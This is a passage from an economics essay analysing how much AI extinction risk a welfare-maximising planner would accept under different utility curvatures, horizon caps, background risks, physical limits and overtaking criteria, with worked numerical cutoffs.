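Exponential growth in variety is a strong assumption. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows that measured GDP can grow at a steady percentage rate even if the number of new goods introduced each year is constant. This requires older goods to keep getting cheaper relative to newer ones, and very old goods to take only a limited share of spending. Two centuries of fairly steady American growth are therefore compatible with a ceiling that rises by a constant amount each year.

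If the ceiling rises linearly, total welfare is finite at any positive discount rate, as it is with log utility under constant growth. Suppose that without AI, each year brings new goods equal to 2% of today's range. If AI raised consumption growth to 30% without bringing new goods faster, the planner with η = 2 would accept an extinction risk of up to 8.5%. The cutoff would be 39% if AI also doubled the annual number of new goods, and 83% if it multiplied that number by ten.

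In an example from *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026), every good eventually goes through its own singularity and becomes free and unlimited, but each does so at a different date and can add at most 1 to flow utility. At date t, people have unlimited amounts of every good numbered up to t, and they spend their money on the next few, which are still scarce. Their flow utility is t + 1/2. Measured GDP grows at a constant 400% per period, yet total discounted welfare is finite, at 1/ρ² + 1/(2ρ), where ρ is the discount rate.

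Automated research could end this steady pace. If the number of new goods each year is proportional to research effort, and machines make research effort grow by 30% a year, variety will eventually grow by 30% a year too, far above any discount rate in these models. Trammell thinks general-purpose robots might bring about in ten years the products that people alone would have taken a thousand years to invent, though adding more workers may not speed up some kinds of development.

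The ceiling could still be finite under either of two different assumptions about people. Trammell's model gives every new kind of good the same potential value. If each new good instead had a ceiling 1% lower than the one before, all the goods anyone could invent would together be worth at most 100 times the first. The model also lets people enjoy any number of goods, although a day has only 24 hours. If there is a maximum variety of goods that anyone can enjoy, the ceiling stops rising once variety reaches it. The planner would then need to know that maximum, which is no easier to estimate than the ceiling itself.

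The ceiling might also stop rising because the market fails to produce new goods. In *Secular Satiation*, Saint-Paul (2017) models an economy where people want only a finite quantity of any one good but never tire of variety. The utility of each good is c − βc²/2, which peaks at c = 1/β, so N goods provide at most N/(2β) in utility. A planner would never let everyone become satiated, because near the peak, consuming slightly less of each existing good barely lowers utility, while using the freed resources to make a new good raises it substantially. Firms may not invent that good, because prices reflect production costs rather than how little people would miss what they gave up. Saint-Paul finds that the same economy can end up satiated or not, depending on how many new goods people expect. If they expect many, they save more, which lowers interest rates and makes invention cheaper to finance.

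As evidence of satiation, Saint-Paul cites Moneta and Chai's finding that household spending on many categories stops rising, or even falls, above some income. In 1968, spending on leisure services peaked at a certain income, but the peak later disappeared, plausibly because the category had come to include new services. Such peaks may also occur without satiation if richer households switch to better alternatives.

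Even if invention does speed up, GDP may not show it. In another of Trammell's examples, food production grows by 5% a year until someone invents the string quartet, whose output grows by 1%. People are better off with both, but as they spend more of their money on music, measured growth falls towards 1%. A planner choosing between two AI futures with measured growth of 10% and 30% could not tell from those numbers which had the higher ceiling.

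### Has the ceiling risen already?

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure past gains in wellbeing without assuming any particular utility function. The value of a statistical life equals lifetime utility divided by the marginal utility of a dollar, so lifetime utility is the value of a statistical life multiplied by that marginal utility. Nobody observes marginal utility, but saving decisions show how fast people expect it to fall, since they are content with an interest rate i only if it falls at the rate i − ρ. This gives

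growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where ρ is now people's own impatience. All three can be in current dollars, which avoids the problem of comparing today's goods with those of 1940.

In the United States between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life grew by 6.0% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. With ρ at 1%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. If the value of life instead rose in proportion to income, the increase was fivefold. The conventional method, which applies a fixed utility function to measured consumption, shows only a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods raised the upper bound on utility.

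This is the only direct evidence for a rising ceiling, and it is fragile. In Trammell and Jones's baseline, all of the gain came before 1980, and lifetime utility has since fallen by 0.5% a year. The result also depends heavily on the interest rate. They use the Treasury bill rate plus 1 percentage point, but if the right margin is 4 points, they calculate that lifetime utility has more than halved since 1940. In the earlier post, Trammell lists other possible explanations for the rise in the value of life. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are, for instance because fewer believe in heaven. They may also now think dangerous jobs are riskier than they used to.

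The formula also provides a new version of the convergence condition. With a constant population and a planner who discounts at people's own rate of impatience, the total is finite if utility grows more slowly than ρ. Substituting the formula for utility growth cancels ρ and leaves

i > growth of the value of a statistical life

This fails over the period since 1940, with 4.7% against 6.0%, but has held since 1980, with 4.9% against 3.4%. If the trend since 1940 continued forever, the total would be infinite even without AI.

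### What people's choices reveal about curvature

The height of the ceiling also depends on the curvature of utility, and estimates of it differ according to the behaviour economists study. When people invest, they accept much lower average returns on bonds than on shares to avoid risk, which suggests that utility is steeply curved. But they also save at fairly low interest rates even though they expect to be richer in the future, which suggests that an extra dollar will still be worth a lot to them then.

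Trammell points out that new products could reconcile the two. If the range of products grows, people will have more to spend their money on later, and the interest rate satisfies

r = ρ + η(g − ℓ)

Suppose the discount rate is 2%, growth is 2% and the interest rate is 3%. An economist who ignores variety would infer a utility curvature of 0.5. The same numbers fit a curvature of 2 with variety growing at 1.5% a year. With a curvature of 0.5, AI makes total welfare infinite if it raises growth to 4%, but with a curvature of 2, it does so only if it raises the growth of variety to 2%.

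Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, likewise finds that growth in product groups encourages saving and lowers the risk-free interest rate. But developing expensive tastes or wanting to keep up with richer neighbours could explain the saving just as well. People in either situation will also need money in the future, but their wealth will not make them any better off than if everyone had stayed poorer. Trammell mentions both possibilities and doesn't claim that new products are the main explanation.

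Studies of saving also disagree with each other. Hall's *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988), which Growiec and Prettner cite, found that Americans' consumption growth hardly responds to interest rates. In the standard model, that implies a γ of 10 or more, far above the range Growiec and Prettner consider. Guvenen (2006), whom they also cite, attributes part of the conflict to differences between the wealthy minority, who do most of the investing and respond strongly to interest rates, and the majority, who do most of the consuming.

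Evidence on labour supply suggests a lower γ. If extra income quickly lost its value, people would work much less as wages rose, but they don't. Chetty's *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006) therefore puts γ at about 1 and finds values above 2 hard to reconcile with how labour supply responds to wages.

Surveys of life satisfaction support a similar conclusion. In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated γ at 1.26 from surveys in more than 50 countries. Killingsworth (2021) found that Americans' everyday wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income, even well above $80,000 a year. These comparisons between people mix the benefit of having more with the benefit of having more than others, so they may overstate how much people would gain if everyone grew richer.

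In the shared example, γ = 1.26 gives cutoffs of 17% for 10% growth and 25% for 30% growth, and puts the ceiling at about 1.6 times present utility. Consumption would have to rise 14-fold, to more than $570,000 a year, to bring people halfway from present utility to the ceiling, which would take 9 years at 30% growth. It would have to rise about 7,000-fold to bring them nine-tenths of the way, which would take 30 years at the same rate. Few people in any survey consume $570,000 a year, and essentially nobody consumes 7,000 times the present level, so the height of the ceiling depends on assuming that γ stays constant far beyond the range of the data.

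Better data on the very rich would not solve this, because even they can buy only goods that already exist. Nathan Rothschild had an enormous fortune and died of an infection in 1836. A survey of people like him could have measured how little another million pounds added to their lives, but not the value of antibiotics, which had not been invented.

Financial choices also cannot show how fast utility is rising. If everyone alive in 2050 were happier by some fixed amount, however much they consumed, no decision about saving or investment would change, although decisions that put lives at risk would, because a longer life would be worth more.

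## What happens if the sum stops at a finite date?

Since nobody knows how much wellbeing people would get from a billion times today's consumption, economists can leave the utility function alone and have the planner count welfare only up to a finite date. This usually makes the total finite. But if γ is below 1 and growth is explosive, the risk the planner accepts then depends mainly on that date.

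The crudest way to keep the sum finite is a *horizon cap*, a date after which welfare no longer counts. The planner can also count only people alive today, so that the sum ends when the last of them dies. A constant yearly chance of extinction shrinks the sum because humanity is less likely to survive to later years, and physical limits shrink it by stopping consumption from growing.

### A fixed end date

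Suppose the planner adds up welfare for T years and ignores everything afterwards. In the shared example with γ = 0.7 and 30% growth, consumption contributes

47.6 × (e^(0.07T) − 1)

to the total with AI. The 0.07 is the 9% yearly rise in utility from consumption, less 2% for discounting. The contribution is finite for any T, but it doubles about every ten years. With the same cap on the future without AI, the risk cutoffs are:

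| Years counted | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 30% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 87% | 48% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 59% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 99.9994% | 65% | 6.4% |
| no cap | any risk | 67% | 6.3% |

With γ = 0.7, a planner who counts welfare over only the next 20 years would refuse a 50% risk of extinction, while one who counts 100 years would accept a 99% risk, even though both make the same assumptions about growth, discounting and the value of life. Once the end date is a century or more away, the smallest acceptable chance of survival falls by a factor of about ten for every 33 years added.

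The last few years before the cap have so much influence because people are richest then. Half of the total with AI comes from the final decade, whether the cap is 50 or 100 years. In the final decade before a 100-year cap, people consume between half a trillion and ten trillion times as much as today. Under log utility, that decade supplies only 7% of the total, and with γ = 2 only 3.5%.

With slower growth, the cutoff takes longer to approach 100%. At 10% growth and γ = 0.7, it is 13% if the planner counts 20 years, 57% for 100 years, and 99% for 500 years.

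With γ = 2, stopping the sum at a finite date makes the planner willing to accept slightly more extinction risk, as a higher discount rate does, because it leaves out the later decades, when AI would no longer bring much gain. The cutoff for acceptable risk is highest, at 9.5%, when the planner counts about 20 years.

When a planner is unsure about the right date, a late date can dominate the result even if it is unlikely to be the right one. Suppose a planner with γ = 0.7 gives a 99% chance that the sum should stop after 50 years and a 1% chance that it should stop after 200. The cutoff is 99.96%, because the 200-year total is so large that 1% of it outweighs everything else.

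Stopping the sum at a finite date does fix one problem with infinite totals, which is that they leave the planner indifferent between a 1% and a 99% extinction risk from the same AI. When the total is finite, reducing the risk from 99% to 1% makes expected welfare with AI 99 times larger, so the planner would give up a great deal for it. But if a singularity arrives before that date and utility has no ceiling, the total is still infinite.

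The drawback of stopping the sum at a finite date is that nothing after that date counts. A planner who counts 50 years is indifferent between an AI that is safe for ever and one that is certain to kill everyone in year 51. The risk the planner accepts also changes as the date approaches. With γ = 0.7, this planner accepts an 87% risk today, but would accept only 48% if the same choice first came up 30 years from now, with 20 years left to count. Always counting the next 50 years avoids that problem, but each year the planner then includes a year that previously counted for nothing, and may abandon the earlier plan as a result.

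Ignorance of the distant future might seem to justify a cap. But ignorance is a reason to consider many possible futures, and a cap gives every one of them a value of zero from a particular morning onwards. (Some economists avoid picking a date by comparing running totals at every date.)

### A cap for the computer's sake

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, stops the sum after a fixed number of years in *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI would change the world economy. The model's planner divides output each year between consumption, computer hardware, research and other capital to maximise an infinite discounted sum of welfare. The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so a program improves a trial plan step by step. The program can't add up infinitely many years, so Epoch stops the sum after 160 years and uses only the first 80 years of the resulting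 plan.

Epoch counts no value after year 160. A planner who knows this has little reason to invest just before that date and would rather consume everything. Epoch uses only the first 80 years, which keeps that behaviour out of the results. It also tried longer horizons and found that the plan hardly changed.

This end date has only a computational justification, but that is enough at GATE's default settings, because later years would add little to the total. The default curvature (γ) is 1.45, in a range from 1 to 6, so flow utility has a ceiling. The default discount rate is 4.75% net of population growth, so year 160 gets about one two-thousandth of the weight of the present year. With γ = 0.7 and permanent 30% growth in the same sum, half of the total would come from the last 16 years before the end date.

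GATE's planner also chooses only how to invest. Adding a constant to every year's utility wouldn't change that choice, so Epoch didn't need to set a value on being alive. Anyone who wanted a risk cutoff from the model would have to supply that value and check again that the 160-year horizon made no difference.

### A yearly chance of extinction

A yearly risk of extinction gives the planner a better reason to neglect the distant future, since nobody may be there to enjoy it. A constant yearly risk, h, adds to the discount rate, as Growiec and Prettner noted, so the expected total is finite if

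ρ + h > (1−γ)g

In the shared example with γ = 0.7 and 30% growth, h would have to exceed 7% a year. Humanity would then last 14 years on average and have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk is the same with or without AI, the planner accepts the following one-off risk on top of it:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Average survival | Cutoff at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
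| 7% or less | 14 years or more | any risk |
| 7.1% | 14 years | 98% |
| 8% | 12.5 years | 83% |
| 10% | 10 years | 61% |
| 20% | 5 years | 27% |

Hardly anyone thinks the risk is this high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's yearly risk at about 0.1%, an often-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Adding this risk to the discount rate raises the growth rate at which the total becomes infinite from 6.7% to 7%.

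A risk that declines over time helps even less, because only its long-run level affects whether the total is finite. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves every ten years. Humanity then has a 24% chance of surviving forever, so the expected total is infinite. If the risk stayed at 10%, the total would be finite.

### When the planner can reduce the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the risk might decline. In the December 2024 version of their paper, the level of technology, A, determines how much people could consume, and better technology is also more dangerous. The planner lets people consume a fraction x of what is possible and gives up the rest for safety. Consumption is then Ax, and the yearly risk of extinction is proportional to

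A^α × x^β

They assume that β is larger than α, so the risk falls if technology improves while consumption stays the same.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the risk rises with technology. Once people are richer, they have more to lose and need the next dollar less, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In their simulation, with γ = 1.5 and ordinary growth of 2%, the risk peaks about 25 years from now and humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself.

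That outcome requires γ above 1, in which case the total is finite even if the sum never stops. With γ below 1, the benefit of consuming a little more grows as fast as the value of surviving, so the planner has no reason to keep reducing the risk. The risk then settles at a constant level, which makes eventual extinction certain.

This constant risk looks like just what the sum needs, but it doesn't help, because the planner chooses it. Take their values of α = 1 and β = 2 with γ = 0.7 and ρ = 2%. The yearly risk settles at 0.3% if technology improves by 2% a year and at 0.09% if it improves by 10%. The faster the growth, the more valuable the future and the more the planner spends to protect it. As growth approaches 13.3%, the chosen risk approaches zero. To rule out anything faster, Trammell and Aschenbrenner have to assume that

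ρ > (1−γ) × g(β−α)/β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, and g(β−α)/β is the growth rate of consumption after the sacrifices for safety. The inequality is therefore the ordinary convergence condition, with no extra term for extinction. Safety spending raises the limit on technology growth below which the planner's sum is finite from 6.7% to 13.3%, but only because consumption then grows half as fast as technology, and the sum is still infinite if technology grows at 30%.

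The background risk can matter more when utility has a ceiling. Suppose γ = 2 and, without AI, humanity would face a 0.1% extinction risk every year forever. If AI leaves that risk unchanged, the cutoff at 30% growth is 6.4%, almost the same as before. If AI removes it immediately, the cutoff is 10.9%. This supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that standing still is not safe, and is a reason to treat the low cutoffs at γ = 2 as incomplete.

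Their argument for faster progress applies best to dangers that come from possessing a technology, such as nuclear weapons, because faster progress shortens the time people are exposed to them. In the AI gamble, the danger comes from developing the technology. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, faster research only brings the same risks sooner, and the planner can avoid them by stopping research altogether.

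### Physical limits

Consumption may stop growing because physical resources run out. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* makes the best-known version of this argument. Karnofsky calculates that at 2% growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The economist Robin Hanson has likewise argued that people can get only a limited amount of value from each atom. At 30% growth, the economy would reach Karnofsky's figure in about 540 years.

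A limit on consumption acts as a ceiling on utility, even if γ is below 1. Suppose that consumption per person grows by 30% a year until it is M times today's level and then stays there:

| Consumption stops at | Reached after | Cutoff, γ = 0.7 | Cutoff, log utility | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's | 23 years | 68% | 39% | 6.3% |
| 1 million times | 46 years | 93% | 53% | 6.3% |
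| 1 billion times | 69 years | 98.6% | 59% | 6.3% |
| no limit | never | any risk | 67% | 6.3% |

With γ = 0.7, these limits cap flow utility at about 5, 35 and 280 times its present level. The total is then finite, but the limits are so high that the planner still accepts enormous risks. If consumption per person could grow to Karnofsky's figure, the planner would accept AI even if humanity had only a one-in-10^16 chance of surviving.

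The limit therefore has to be close to the size of today's economy to make the planner cautious. Even if nobody could consume more than ten times as much as people do now, the cutoff at γ = 0.7 would be 21%. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries nearly 10,000 times as much power as people use today. If sunlight were the only source of energy and consumption could grow only in proportion to energy use, the cutoff would be about 81%.

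Limits on matter and energy also don't directly imply limits on wellbeing. A course of antibiotics contains very little of either but can save a life. The planner needs Hanson's claim, which is harder to establish than a count of atoms because it concerns what people could ever find valuable.

Growth could still be explosive for a while before any limit stopped it. According to the forum post *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Davidson tentatively suggested in 2021 that there was a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year lasting at least ten years before 2100. Ten years of 30% growth would make people about 20 times richer. If growth then returned to 2%, the cutoff would be 44% with γ = 0.7, 27% with log utility and 6.1% with γ = 2. If AI had only a 30% chance of causing such a boom and otherwise left growth unchanged, the cutoffs would be 19%, 10% and 1.9%.

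Physical limits are the easiest to defend as facts about the world rather than modelling choices. Epoch's GATE model includes some of them, such as the supply of energy and the heat that computers give off. But for a planner with γ = 0.7, the exact level of the limits matters as much as a horizon cap does, and estimates of that level differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

### Counting only people alive today

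Some philosophers hold that an action can be good or bad only for people who will exist whether or not it is taken, so on their view failing to create future generations harms nobody. Economists may leave future people out for the more practical reason that governments rarely give them much weight.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes this practical approach. The paper assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. A one-off risk of extinction, 1% in the baseline, arrives at the end of a ten-year period. If s is the share of income spent on safety during those years, the best choice satisfies

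s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. A rough calculation with cautious numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of income. Jones's full baseline assumes that spending reduces the risk more effectively, and the best choice there is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varies the uncertain numbers at random, the best choice averages 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of cases it is to spend nothing, because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

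The value of remaining life is formally an infinite sum of future utility, which can diverge. In place of this sum, Jones uses the $10 million that American agencies use for the value of a life, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. That figure comes from people who were not expecting explosive growth, so no assumption about AI can make it infinite. Jones calls it conservative for this reason.

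The ten years in this model set the date of the danger, not the end of the sum, since the $10 million covers everything that happens to the survivors afterwards. Jones bases the period on the recent pace of AI progress and also checks others. The best share is 16.9% for five years and 10.2% for twenty.

Leaving out future people also serves Jones's aim of showing that heavy spending on safety is worthwhile even for selfish people. Including anyone else only strengthens the case. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to spend on safety from 15.8% to 29.5%.

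But this reasoning doesn't apply to the gamble on AI. Future people would gain from the growth as well as lose from extinction, so ignoring them can make the planner either more or less cautious. Suppose the planner counts only people alive today, each of whom has exactly 40 years left and discounts the future at 2%. At 30% growth, the cutoff is 78% with γ = 0.7, which is lower than when everyone counts, and 8.9% with γ = 2, which is higher.

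It also may not make the total finite. In the last example, everyone died at a set time. Economists more often assume a constant death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year also gives people 40 more years on average, but a few would live for centuries. With γ = 0.7 and 30% growth, those few make the total infinite, because the death rate and the discount rate add up to 4.5%, half the 9% needed to keep it finite.

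Longer lives would make this quirk of the formula a real possibility. The 1,400-year lives that Bostrom considers have a finite total only because he assigns a fixed quality to each year after the launch. If quality rose with consumption, as it does in the shared example with γ = 0.7, it would grow by about 9% a year in the long run. The total would then be infinite even with Bostrom's 3% discount rate and even if it counted no future people.

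Bostrom values each extra year less as a life gets longer, using the CRRA formula with a curvature of 0.26. On that measure, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. In the simplest version of the choice, without discounting, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. With a curvature below 1, the value of a life still grows without limit as it gets longer.

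Restricting the sum to existing people is a moral position, not just a convenience, but Bostrom presents it as only one way of looking at the question. In a note on the forum version, he explains that he originally planned to include an analysis from an impersonal perspective but set it aside to keep the text from growing further. He also excludes what he calls "arcane" considerations, and concedes in a footnote that including them might make the expected remaining lifespan infinite with or without superintelligence, in which case the planner would again be comparing two infinite totals.

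Counting only existing people also does not settle whose remaining years set the horizon. If AI brought wealth but no medical progress, with γ = 0.7 and 30% growth, someone with ten years left would accept a 24% risk and someone with 60 years left 93%. Bostrom, however, concludes that the old and the sick should be in more of a hurry, because they are the least likely to live until a later launch that might have saved them.

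## Can futures be ranked when no total is finite?

If the planner caps the horizon, the ranking depends on the cutoff date. To avoid choosing one, the planner can compare the futures' running totals at every date and favor the future that stays ahead from some date onward. The full totals need not be finite, because each comparison covers a finite number of years.

### Ramsey's shortfall from Bliss

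Economists arrived at this method while studying saving. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it cares equally about every generation. He called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible", but without discounting, the total is infinite for any nation that lives well forever. He therefore assumed that enjoyment has a highest attainable level, which he named Bliss, and added up how far each year falls short of it. The best plan has the smallest total shortfall.

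In the shared example with γ = 2, Bliss is the utility ceiling of 7, and a year with consumption c falls short of it by 1/c. If consumption grows at rate g, the shortfalls add up to 1/g, which is 50 at 2% growth and 10 at 10% growth. A perfectly safe AI that raised growth to 10% would therefore gain 40 units of utility, worth a little under seven years of life at today's standard. After extinction, every year falls short by 7 for ever, so the loss is infinite and this planner refuses even a one-in-a-billion risk of it.

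Ramsey used the same reasoning to derive a rule for saving. Spending an extra pound today brings its marginal utility now but delays the whole approach to Bliss. These effects balance when the amount saved, multiplied by marginal utility, equals the gap between Bliss and present utility. With γ = 2 and consumption of 1, marginal utility and the gap are both 1, so people should save as much as they consume. In Ramsey's own example, a family with £500 a year saves about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

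Ramsey's method works only if utility has a ceiling and approaches it quickly. He simply dismissed the idea that wealth could raise enjoyment without limit. If γ is 1.5 and consumption rises by the same amount every year, the shortfall from the ceiling shrinks so slowly that it adds up to infinity. Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that such sums need not converge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) recounts.

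Von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, removed the need for Bliss by comparing two plans directly. Atsumi introduced the same approach that year, and Gale (1967) and Brock (1970) refined it for economies with many industries, according to the history in Cai and Nitta (2008), *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems*.

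### Overtaking, catching up and weak maximality

Suppose path A gives a utility of 5 every year, while path B gives 3 in the first year and 6 in every later year. Path C gives 4 in the first year and then alternates between 2 and 6, while path D gives 3 in the first year and 4 in every later year. The running totals are:

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
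| A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 |

All four totals are infinite. B is ahead of A from the fourth year onwards, so B ranks higher. C is ahead of D in every odd year and behind in every even year, so neither ranks above the other.

Let L(T) be path X's lead over path Y at date T, meaning X's total welfare up to T minus Y's. Von Weizsäcker's rule ranks X at least as high as Y if L(T) is never negative after some date. Later economists use stricter and looser versions of this rule.

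- X *overtakes* Y if, from some date onwards, L(T) always stays above some fixed positive number.
- X *catches up* with Y if, for every positive number ε, however small, L(T) stays above −ε from some date onwards.
- X is *weakly maximal* if no available path overtakes it.

The ε matters when two totals are finite and equal. A path that gives 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on has the same total as a path that gives 1 at once and nothing afterwards. Its running total is always lower, but it still counts as catching up because the gap shrinks towards zero. Authors use different names for this condition. Belyakov (2019), in *On a sufficient condition for infinite horizon optimal control problems*, calls a path "overtaking optimal" if it catches up with every rival, and notes that a standard textbook uses "catching up" for the same condition.

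Weak maximality (Brock's notion) is much easier to satisfy. In one of Belyakov's examples, the running total is the position of something like a swing, which the planner can push forwards or backwards. Pushing forwards with constant force is weakly maximal. A rival who pumps the swing in rhythm sends it further and further forwards, but also further and further back, and so never stays ahead. In the same way, C and D are both weakly maximal if they are the only paths available.

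### The AI gamble without discounting

To apply overtaking to the gamble, the planner compares expected running totals. If W0(T) and WA(T) are the totals up to date T without AI and with AI if humanity survives, the planner accepts when (1 − δ)WA(T) is ahead of W0(T) at every date after some point. The risk cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − the limit of W0(T)/WA(T) as T grows

With log utility and no discounting, flow utility after t years is 6 + gt, so total utility over T years is 6T + gT²/2. As T grows, the squared term dominates, and the ratio of the total without AI to the total with AI approaches g0/gA. The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − g0/gA, which is 80% if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and 93% if it raises growth to 30%. The value of a year of life doesn't affect this cutoff, because the 6T it contributes becomes negligible.

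With γ = 0.7, utility from consumption grows by 0.6% a year without AI and by 3% a year with AI-driven growth of 10%. The ratio W0(T)/WA(T) approaches zero, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. With γ = 2, both running totals rise by about 7 a year in the long run. Their ratio approaches 1, so the cutoff is zero, as in Ramsey's method.

The discounted cutoffs approach the same values as the discount rate falls to zero, provided that the discounted totals stay finite:

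| Curvature γ | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 0.01% | Overtaking, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk | no verdict | no verdict | any risk |
| 1 (log utility) | 36% | 75% | 79.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.54% | 0.06% | zero |

All of these figures assume 10% growth with AI. In the first row, the overtaking criterion ranks the two futures even though their discounted totals do not.

Overtaking also works with discounted running totals. It gives an answer for every "not defined" cell in Growiec and Prettner's results, where both totals are infinite, and that answer is always to accept. At a 99% risk of extinction, the AI future's running total moves permanently ahead after about 75 years if growth is 30%, and after about 600 years if growth is 5%.

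Growiec and Prettner say the answer is obvious without discounting, because a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value and one that ends has only finite value. That is right if AI makes extinction certain, but it isn't enough to decide whether to take a gamble that humanity may survive. In that case, the planner with log utility and no discounting accepts an extinction risk of almost 80%.

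The final ranking can take a very long time to settle. With log utility and 10% growth, the AI future moves ahead after 200 years if the extinction risk is 50%, after 840 years if it is 70%, and after 9,480 years if it is 79%. With γ = 2 and a 1% risk, the AI future is ahead from the second year until about year 573, then permanently behind. With a one-in-a-million risk, it stays ahead for 5.7 million years, but the planner still rejects it because it eventually falls behind.

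The cutoff also jumps at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99 the planner accepts a 99% risk, because the AI future moves ahead permanently after about 6,650 years. At γ = 1.01 the planner rejects a 50% risk, although the AI future leads from about year 220 to about year 5,080.

Overtaking removes the strangest feature of infinite totals, the planner's indifference between a 1% and a 99% risk from the same AI. The running total is 99 times as large at every date with the lower risk, so the planner prefers the safer AI. Delay also matters again, because if AI brings 10% growth, waiting a year leaves survivors about 8% poorer at every later date. With γ = 0.7, this lowers utility from consumption by 2.4%, so the planner will wait if the pause raises the chance of survival from 50% to at least 51.2%. With log utility or γ = 2, any reduction in risk justifies a thousand-year pause.

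Overtaking still requires every running total to be finite. It therefore can't rank two risky versions of the same future if that future includes a singularity and utility is unbounded, or if fat-tailed beliefs about growth make expected utility infinite at a single date.

### A jump in wealth and a rise in growth

Suppose AI immediately makes everyone ten times richer but leaves growth at 2%. With γ = 0.7, this multiplies utility from consumption by 10^0.3, or about 2, at every date. The running total eventually doubles too, so the cutoff is about 50%. With log utility, the tenfold jump adds 2.3 to flow utility every year. Flow utility grows without limit even without AI, so this fixed addition becomes a negligible share of it, and the cutoff is zero. If the risk is 1%, the AI future falls behind after about 22,000 years.

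A permanent rise in growth works differently under log utility because its benefit keeps increasing. Raising growth from 2% to 10% adds 0.08 to flow utility after one year, 0.8 after ten and 8 after a hundred. Extinction would remove 6 + 0.02t of flow utility in year t. The gain and the loss both grow linearly, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other, and the planner accepts some risk. If the economy would otherwise never grow, the loss would stay at 6 a year and even the tenfold jump would justify a risk of up to 28%.

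This distinction leads to odd choices. A planner with log utility and no discounting accepts a 4.7% risk to raise growth permanently from 2% to 2.1%. But the same planner refuses any risk for 50 years of 30% growth followed by a return to 2%, although that boom would leave everyone about 1.2 million times richer than they would otherwise be.

So the 80% cutoff depends on growth staying at 10% forever. If growth ever returned to 2%, even after a billion years, the cutoff would be zero. If physical limits eventually hold consumption to the same maximum with or without AI, then AI only brings that maximum forward. The gain from AI is then finite and the loss from extinction is infinite, so the undiscounted planner refuses any extinction risk for every value of γ, including 0.7.

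### Why take expectations first?

These cutoffs come from averaging over survival and extinction at each date and then comparing the running totals. The planner could instead compare first, applying overtaking separately to each outcome of the gamble. The AI future then overtakes the ordinary one if humanity survives, but the ordinary future overtakes the AI future if humanity dies out. These rankings are the same whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or 99.9999%, and they contain no amounts that the planner could weight by probability, so they don't determine whether to accept the gamble.

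The choice of order therefore needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines classical utilitarianism as identifying the good with the expected sum of wellbeing over time. If the sums are finite, averaging first and adding first give the same answer, so the definition covers both. It doesn't specify the order for infinite sums. The encyclopedia averages at each date when it treats a yearly chance of extinction as a discount rate, but it doesn't defend that order for sums that diverge.

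A better justification for taking expectations first starts with planners who count only a finite number of years. Each can use ordinary expected utility, because every total is finite. If all planners with horizons beyond some number of years agree about the gamble, it seems reasonable for a planner who counts every year to agree with them. Taking expectations first gives the ranking they agree on.

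This requires the same horizon for survival and extinction. If the planner counted up to year T for survival and year 2T for extinction, the cutoff under log utility would be 50% instead of 80%. But the planner would then be counting more of the same ordinary future in one case than in the other, which is hard to defend.

The more serious problem is that the date from which the planners agree depends on the risk. With γ = 2, it is about year 573 for a 1% risk and year 5.7 million for a one-in-a-million risk. A planner with any fixed horizon accepts a small enough risk, but a planner with no horizon accepts none. The planner with no horizon prefers safe AI to the ordinary future and the ordinary future to extinction, yet chooses the ordinary future over every gamble between safe AI and extinction. This violates the axiom that Arrow and Priebsch used against planners who accept any risk short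 of certain extinction, though those planners violate it in the opposite direction.

### Why infinite futures have no simple score

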